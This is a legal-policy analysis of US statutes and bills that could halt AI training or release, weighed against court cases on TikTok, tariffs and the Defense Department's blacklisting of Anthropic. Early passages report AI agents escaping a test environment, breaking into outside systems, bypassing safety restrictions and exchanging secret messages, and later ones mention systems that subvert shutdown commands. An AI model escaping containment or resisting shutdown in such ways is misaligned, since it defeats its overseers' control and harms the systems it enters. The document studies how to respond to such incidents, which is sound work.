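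OpenAI said it had been running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, to measure their skill. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700. It adds that OpenAI later admitted to other intrusions, including one into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, and to leaking images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

It is doubtful that the bill would have covered this incident, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) OpenAI would say that everything the agents did was part of a test. The government would reply that the test took place inside OpenAI, but the break-in was at Hugging Face.

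The government's reading is more sensible, and the draft partly supports it. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and an environment is not controlled if 700 agents have left it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft never defines, so that testing does not have to be controlled. A careful judge could rule either way.

OpenAI could also deny that the agents had pursued an unintended goal. It had prompted them to break into computer systems, and they did, but they hit the wrong target. The government would answer that the agents had bypassed safety restrictions without permission, which the draft gives as an example of losing control.

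Even if the incident counted, the bill would not have covered the stronger model, because that model was unreleased and the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. The Secretary could perhaps have shut down only Sol, which paying customers were using. But if Sol first went on sale in 2026, it had earned nothing in 2025 and would have failed the revenue test.

The department might also have heard about the breach only after four weeks. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that a large group of its agents had reached the internet and were exchanging secret messages, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Companies then have 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it.

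An extra clause could fix the worst of these problems:

> An incident that begins during testing is a covered incident if the technology enters any computer system outside the test environment without authorization. The Secretary may then order the developer to stop running, testing or training that technology, whether or not the developer has earned revenue from it or offered it to others.

Another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment language to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes that bill as mainly about risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers.

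### Halts that Congress imposes itself

Congress can also impose the halt in the law itself. This avoids most of the arguments that defeated the COVID-era measures, because no official or agency has to find the power in a statute or decide when to use it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take this approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary of the same name, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

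The bill clearly includes the power to stop training, since it forbids development as well as deployment. The scope of the ban is much less clear. The summary defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders's office also said the bill would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, while the summary has the agency supervise the removal of that ability. Developers would need to know which is right, because they could go to prison for violating the ban.

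The pause has a condition for ending but no date. If the President never nominated a head for the new agency, or the Senate refused to confirm one, the pause might continue for years. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to want the regulator in place, while anyone who wants a permanent halt has an equally strong reason to obstruct it. Once the agency started approving models, its decisions would face the usual tests, because Congress would then have delegated authority to it.

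Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of new AI data centers. The moratorium would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

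Unlike a law with a sunset clause, the moratorium continues if Congress does nothing, and a President who supported it could veto a bill to end it. It is still lawful, because Congress may pass permanent laws. The requirement for express words would not bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium in any words that clearly had that effect.

The moratorium would probably do well in court, but it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous project, because a company could keep training in the data centers it already has. The bill would slow training runs a few years from now, and it would also stop construction for harmless AI services. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that it would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs for families. Owners of half-built data centers might also demand compensation, although a 32-month building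 ban at Lake Tahoe survived such a claim.

A more basic weakness of these halts is that Congress acts slowly and has to write laws for whole categories of projects. It could not easily pass a law against one company's training run, partly because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. Someone outside Congress therefore has to be able to decide whether to halt a single model in an emergency.

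### A halt that needs a judge's approval

Anthropic would give that decision to a judge. In June it published a framework that called for a government power to stop dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under that bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would be in Washington according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

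The strict conditions require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who test the models.

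An order under this draft would be harder to overturn than any of the others, because a judge would already have examined the evidence and found the danger real. The company would have been heard, and no official could extend the halt alone. But the draft covers only a model's release or use, so it could not stop a training run.

It would also be slow. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model can help a novice make a virus, and the developer plans to publish the weights on Friday. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell Commerce, which may leave the department one day to write its petition. The developer would argue that the danger is not imminent, since a terrorist would need months to turn instructions into a weapon. By the time the judge ruled, the weights could be on thousands of computers.

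Safety advocates criticized the draft for this and other reasons. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would keep states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but not what might happen if it weren't blocked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators, who would need no license, to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Weak audits would also matter in court, because Commerce would probably rely on the evaluators' findings.

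Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the design to workplace safety law, under which judges can act quickly in an emergency. He also accepted that the bar for using the power could not be so high that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

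Mowshowitz is right about the first few days, but Cimino's worry about abuse grows more serious the longer a halt lasts. A statute could satisfy both by letting the Secretary stop a model for 72 hours on her own authority and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer would lose three days to a mistaken order, and the judge would have some time to read the evidence while the weights stayed where they were.

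Cimino said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls alone. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If the Commerce Department repeated its June export controls under such a law, Anthropic's lawyers could cite that bar to challenge them. The revised text should make clear whether Anthropic means the bar to cover national security powers and export controls.

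The results differ most on whether anyone could stop a training run:

| Proposal | Who decides | Can it stop a training run? | Likely result in court | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA order | President | Only with foreign property involved | Mostly fails | American companies using their own computers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not listed | Shutdown of a released system probably stands; a training halt probably fails | Unreleased models, and dangers found before an incident |
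| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Yes | Within Congress's power, but with disputes over what it covers | A clear definition |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Congress | No | Probably stands | Data centers that already exist |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | No | Very likely stands | Time |

### What January 2027 means for the bills

None of these proposals is law as of December 2026. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it, and it starts over in committee.

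Lieu hopes to avoid that. In November he said that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Both chambers would have to approve it in about four weeks, and it is still in its first committee, House Homeland Security. If he fails, he will be better placed to try again because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking position, on November 18.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders made that declaration in a speech on December 2, but it had no legal effect because only the President can declare a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. He is set to lead the Senate's health, education and labor committee, not the Commerce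 Committee, and will be able to hold hearings there. The data center moratorium bill will also expire unless Congress passes it first.

The FRONTIER Act may return in a different form. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. Anthropic's draft has no deadline because nobody has introduced it. The company has promised to rewrite the draft's section on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

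Democratic control makes hearings and votes on these bills more likely, but not enactment, because President Trump can veto whatever passes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill with sponsors from both parties therefore has the best chance, and Lieu's bill already has one Republican sponsor. If he has to file it again in January, he can add training to the list of things the Secretary may stop.

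## Whether explicit statutes survive better

A halt statute that names its powers and limits them would probably survive in court more often than an improvised order. The evidence that the statute itself would survive is stronger than the evidence that each order issued under it would, because a company can challenge an order by claiming that the official violated the same limits that help protect the statute. Recent cases about TikTok, tariffs and the Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic illustrate both effects.

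### The argument in four steps

1. Courts tend to reject large new powers that officials find in general words.
2. Express words answer that objection, because judges no longer have to infer that the legislature meant to grant the power.
3. An express power can still leave an official too much discretion. Narrow limits answer that separate objection.
4. A law that is both explicit and narrow therefore avoids two of the main objections to an improvised order, so it has better odds.

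The first step describes a tendency that has exceptions. The vaccine rule for health workers survived in court even though the statute behind it was worded generally. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that in August 2026 the federal trade court let President Trump use IEEPA to end the duty-free treatment of low-value parcels. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had held that the same statute authorizes no tariffs.

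The second step has the best support, because judges who ruled against the government often described what would have changed their minds. Kavanaugh wanted specific authorization from Congress for the eviction moratorium, and Gorsuch listed words that would have allowed the tariffs.

The third step matters less in federal court, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for delegating too much power since the 1930s. Even a loosely limited halt statute would probably pass the federal test today. Limits are still worth having in a state like Michigan, or in case the federal test becomes stricter. They also help defend the law against free speech claims, where judges ask whether a law restricts more than it needs to.

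Explicit wording can create new problems, though the conclusion assumes it doesn't. A law that names AI models invites a free speech claim that a general law on electricity or computing might not.

### The same policy under two laws

The best test would be the same measure tried under both kinds of law. There are three such pairs.

| Policy | Under a general law | Under an explicit law | What else differed |
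|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium | CDC orders, 2020–21: the Supreme Court ended them | CARES Act, 2020: ran its full 120 days | Congress's version covered far fewer homes |
| TikTok ban | IEEPA orders, 2020: judges blocked them before they took effect | 2024 statute: the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously | Four more years of evidence, and broad support in Congress |
| Worldwide tariffs | IEEPA, 2025–26: the Supreme Court rejected them | Section 122, 2026: the trade court ruled against them, but an appeals court let them continue | Lower rates and a 150-day limit |

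Comparing Congress's eviction moratorium with the CDC's provides weak evidence, because Congress's was so limited that landlords had little reason to challenge it. Congress's one-month extension of the CDC order in January 2021 is a better comparison, because it covered the same tenants and landlords, and even the Sixth Circuit accepted that the order was lawful for that month.

The TikTok pair is the strongest comparison, since the target, the government's worry and the remedy were all nearly the same. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to forbid business with the app because a Chinese company, ByteDance, owned it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts that federal judges blocked the bans because the bans exceeded the President's powers under IEEPA. The main obstacle was the statute's exception for informational materials. The pair shows the danger of borrowing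 a law with its own exceptions as well as of using general words.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that named TikTok and ByteDance. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, it forbade American companies to distribute, maintain or update the app unless its U.S. operation was separated from Chinese control. TikTok could no longer argue that the statute didn't cover it, so it had to argue that the statute was unconstitutional. It lost at the Supreme Court on January 17, 2025, a week after oral argument. Justice Gorsuch was more cautious than his colleagues but agreed that "the problem appears real and the response to it not unconstitutional" (Stohr 2025, *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown*).

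The court of appeals in Washington rejected all of TikTok's constitutional claims, including its argument that the law was a bill of attainder because it named one company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The judges did not regard the law as a punishment, because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. An AI law that named one developer could rely on the same reasoning if it let the developer resume training after fixing a specified danger, but not if it banned the developer permanently.

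An American AI company would still have good reasons to distinguish the TikTok case. The Supreme Court stressed that a foreign adversary could control the app and its data on about 170 million Americans, and warned that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own analysis.

### Tariffs under section 122

On February 20, 2026, the day the Supreme Court rejected his IEEPA tariffs, Trump imposed a new 10% tariff on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122, one of the capped tariff laws that Roberts had cited, limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days. According to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), the tariff took effect on February 24 and was due to end on July 24.

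Importers and states sued again, and on May 7 the trade court ruled for them 2–1. The statute requires a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit or a similar problem. Trump's proclamation cited, among other things, a $1.2 trillion goods trade deficit, according to the Cato Institute. The majority held that none of the deficits he listed was a balance-of-payments deficit as Congress understood the term in 1974, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The court protected only the importers that had sued and shown an injury.

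The tariff stayed in force for everyone else. On June 11 the Federal Circuit let the government keep collecting it during the appeal because the government was likely to win, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that two businesses were still asking that court to uphold the trade court's ruling around the start of September. The 150 days had run out by then.

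This pair partly supports the argument. The law firm Thompson Coburn points out that the IEEPA cases were about whether the statute authorized tariffs at all, while the section 122 case was about whether the President had a proper basis for using it. Section 122's explicit wording shifted the dispute from whether the power existed to whether the conditions for using it were met. That helps the government, because judges are more willing to accept an official's judgment about facts than about the reach of her own authority. But the government can still lose, especially when the conditions include a technical term whose meaning has changed in fifty years. The meaning of "training run" might change as much, so a halt statute should define such terms in its text.

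The caps also limited how much importers could lose if the tariff proved unlawful. If the Federal Circuit ultimately rules against the section 122 tariff, importers will have paid a 10% charge for five months. The IEEPA tariffs were higher and lasted longer, and in November the government was still arguing that the trade court could not order refunds for every importer, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

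### Blacklisting Anthropic under two statutes

In 2026, the Defense Department tried to use existing procurement laws against Anthropic, an AI developer whose contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

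On March 3 Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts:

- **The 2010 law** covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Secretary must first consult certain officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.
- **The 2018 law** covers the risk of sabotage, data theft or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product the government buys. Its definition does not mention an adversary. Challenges go directly to the court of appeals in Washington.

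Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the first law in her August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, and the Department conceded procedural errors. Hegseth had written that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but the Department's records did not show which ones it had considered. The law also gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. Lin doubted that the Department feared sabotage at all, because on March 4 a senior official had written to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract.

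Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the label under the second law, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered authorized and necessary, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave the Department extra deference on national security and read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

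Henderson's reading seems better, because a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions suggests that "otherwise manipulate" means something similar. Judges read the CDC's list the same way. But the Department also had a fair concern. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

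The appeals court's ruling is the best recent evidence against the first step of the argument. An official stretched a general phrase to cover an American AI company in an unforeseen kind of dispute, and he won. It helped him that the government was acting as a military customer and that Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Neither would be true of a halt order, though courts might defer to the government on national security there too.

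Lin's ruling is also a warning for halt statutes. The 2010 law had the features a careful drafter wants, including a definition, required findings and a duty to consider milder measures, and they helped Anthropic win. Its limits worked as Congress intended. A Secretary who cannot support a required finding or gets the procedure wrong could lose under a good halt statute, as Hegseth did, so officials should rehearse the steps in advance.

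Having two statutes also helped the Department. Lin first blocked the label in March, and within hours the same senior official insisted that it remained in force under the other law, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

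### Would training or release count as speech?

A developer that cannot dispute what a halt statute covers would challenge the statute as unconstitutional, as TikTok did. The developer's free speech claim would depend on whether the order stops training or publication.

Training an AI model looks more like conduct than speech, because it consists of running computers to produce a long list of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. The developer would answer that it chooses the training data and shapes how the model responds, much as an editor shapes a magazine. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech since around 2000, because programmers use it to share ideas. But in 2001 one upheld an order against posting code that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code did, not what it expressed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early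 in a case, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. The Supreme Court hasn't decided any of these questions for AI models.

A judge might avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok. The Court assumed that it applied and used an intermediate test, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The TikTok law passed this test because its purpose was to keep Americans' data from China. The appeals court had upheld the law under a stricter test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. An order to stop training a model because it can help a novice make a virus would probably pass the intermediate test too, but an order to stop because the model gives politically slanted answers would face the stricter test and probably fail.

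Publishing weights is closer to ordinary speech, and judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop a publication in advance. In the nearest precedent, a federal judge in 1979 barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The case suggests that a judge may accept such an order when the danger is mass death, but it also shows that the order achieves little once somebody else publishes.

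Even an order that restricts only conduct can violate the First Amendment if an official issues it to punish a critic, and no wording in a statute can protect the order from evidence of that motive. Lin held that the Department had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, and she relied partly on Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Lawfare had predicted that his statements might defeat the government's case.

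### Vagueness and due process

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and judges apply this rule most strictly to crimes and to limits on speech. A ban on "superintelligence" with prison terms could be challenged on this ground. A halt order to one company is much safer, because it can identify the training run and the computers and specify exactly what the developer must stop.

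Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. Lin found that the Department had shown no urgency that justified skipping this step. The appeals court accepted the Department's claim of urgency under the 2018 law. A halt statute can let the Secretary act first in a true emergency, but she should have to explain the hurry:

> (a) The Secretary may not base an order on a developer's opinions or the viewpoints in a model's output.
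> (b) The Secretary may issue an order without prior notice only after stating in writing why the danger cannot wait for a hearing.

Subsection (a) would not stop a dishonest official, but it would give government lawyers a reason to object before the order goes out.

### Can three pairs prove anything?

Three pairs, one of them still unresolved, cannot show how much an explicit law improves the odds. They are also not a random sample. Congress tends to pass an explicit law when both parties want it, and judges may be more comfortable with a popular measure whatever its wording. The TikTok law, for example, passed with large majorities in both chambers. The best evidence that wording still matters is that judges mostly cited the text when they rejected the general laws. Judges don't always state their real reasons, but they gave the same explanation in cases as different as those on rent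 and import duties.

Politics explains some of the votes. The Justices divided 6–3 along party lines on evictions and student debt. In the Anthropic cases, Biden appointed Lin (National Review, *Court Grants Anthropic Injunction Against Trump Admin’s ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*, 2026), and Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined him (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

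Judges' politics explain the paired cases less well. Trump appointed one of the judges who blocked his TikTok orders in 2020 and two of the six Justices who rejected his IEEPA tariffs. Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favor, is also a Republican appointee. If politics does influence judges, explicit wording becomes more valuable, because it gives an unsympathetic judge less room to rule against the order.

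### Why not just improvise?

An official who needs an order for only three months might not care whether it survives for a year. The CDC's moratorium and the IEEPA tariffs each lasted about a year. The section 122 tariff stayed in effect for most importers until its July deadline, even though the trade court had ruled against it in May.

Whether an improvised AI halt would last as long as the tariffs did depends on what judges do while the case is pending. The tariffs continued partly because the government could refund importers later. An AI developer could argue that no refund would restore a lost lead, and the 2020 TikTok orders never took effect. But in April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The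 law firm Jones Walker reports that the judges admitted the case raised "novel and difficult questions". An improvised halt is therefore risky. The government would be most likely to keep it in force during a war, and an official who lost early might not get a second chance to stop the model.

A narrow statute has a cost that improvisers avoid, because judges may infer that Congress withheld every power it left out. The capped tariff laws hurt the government in just this way in the IEEPA case. Congress can reduce the risk with one sentence:

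> This Act does not limit any power that another law or the Constitution gives to the President or a federal agency.

The sentence preserves only powers that already exist. It would help a President who had to stop an AI system that was attacking the country in a way Congress did not foresee when it wrote the halt statute. A training halt under IEEPA would probably fail in court, and the sentence would not change that.

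### A law that nobody enforces

TikTok lost in every court but kept operating. President Biden said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). The app went dark but soon returned (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). President Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, until a new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

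Fear of the TikTok law's penalties did lead Apple and Google to keep the app out of their stores for nearly a month. A halt statute would be even easier to ignore, because it normally provides that the Secretary *may* issue an order, so she would break no law by doing nothing. Requiring an order after certain findings would not help much, because she could decline to make the findings, and judges rarely force officials to enforce a law.

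Congress has better ways to apply pressure. It could require testers to report a dangerous result to the congressional committees as well as to the Secretary, who would have ten days to issue an order or explain in writing why she has not. It could also let state attorneys general sue a developer that defies an order, so that a later administration could not make the order meaningless by refusing to collect the fines.
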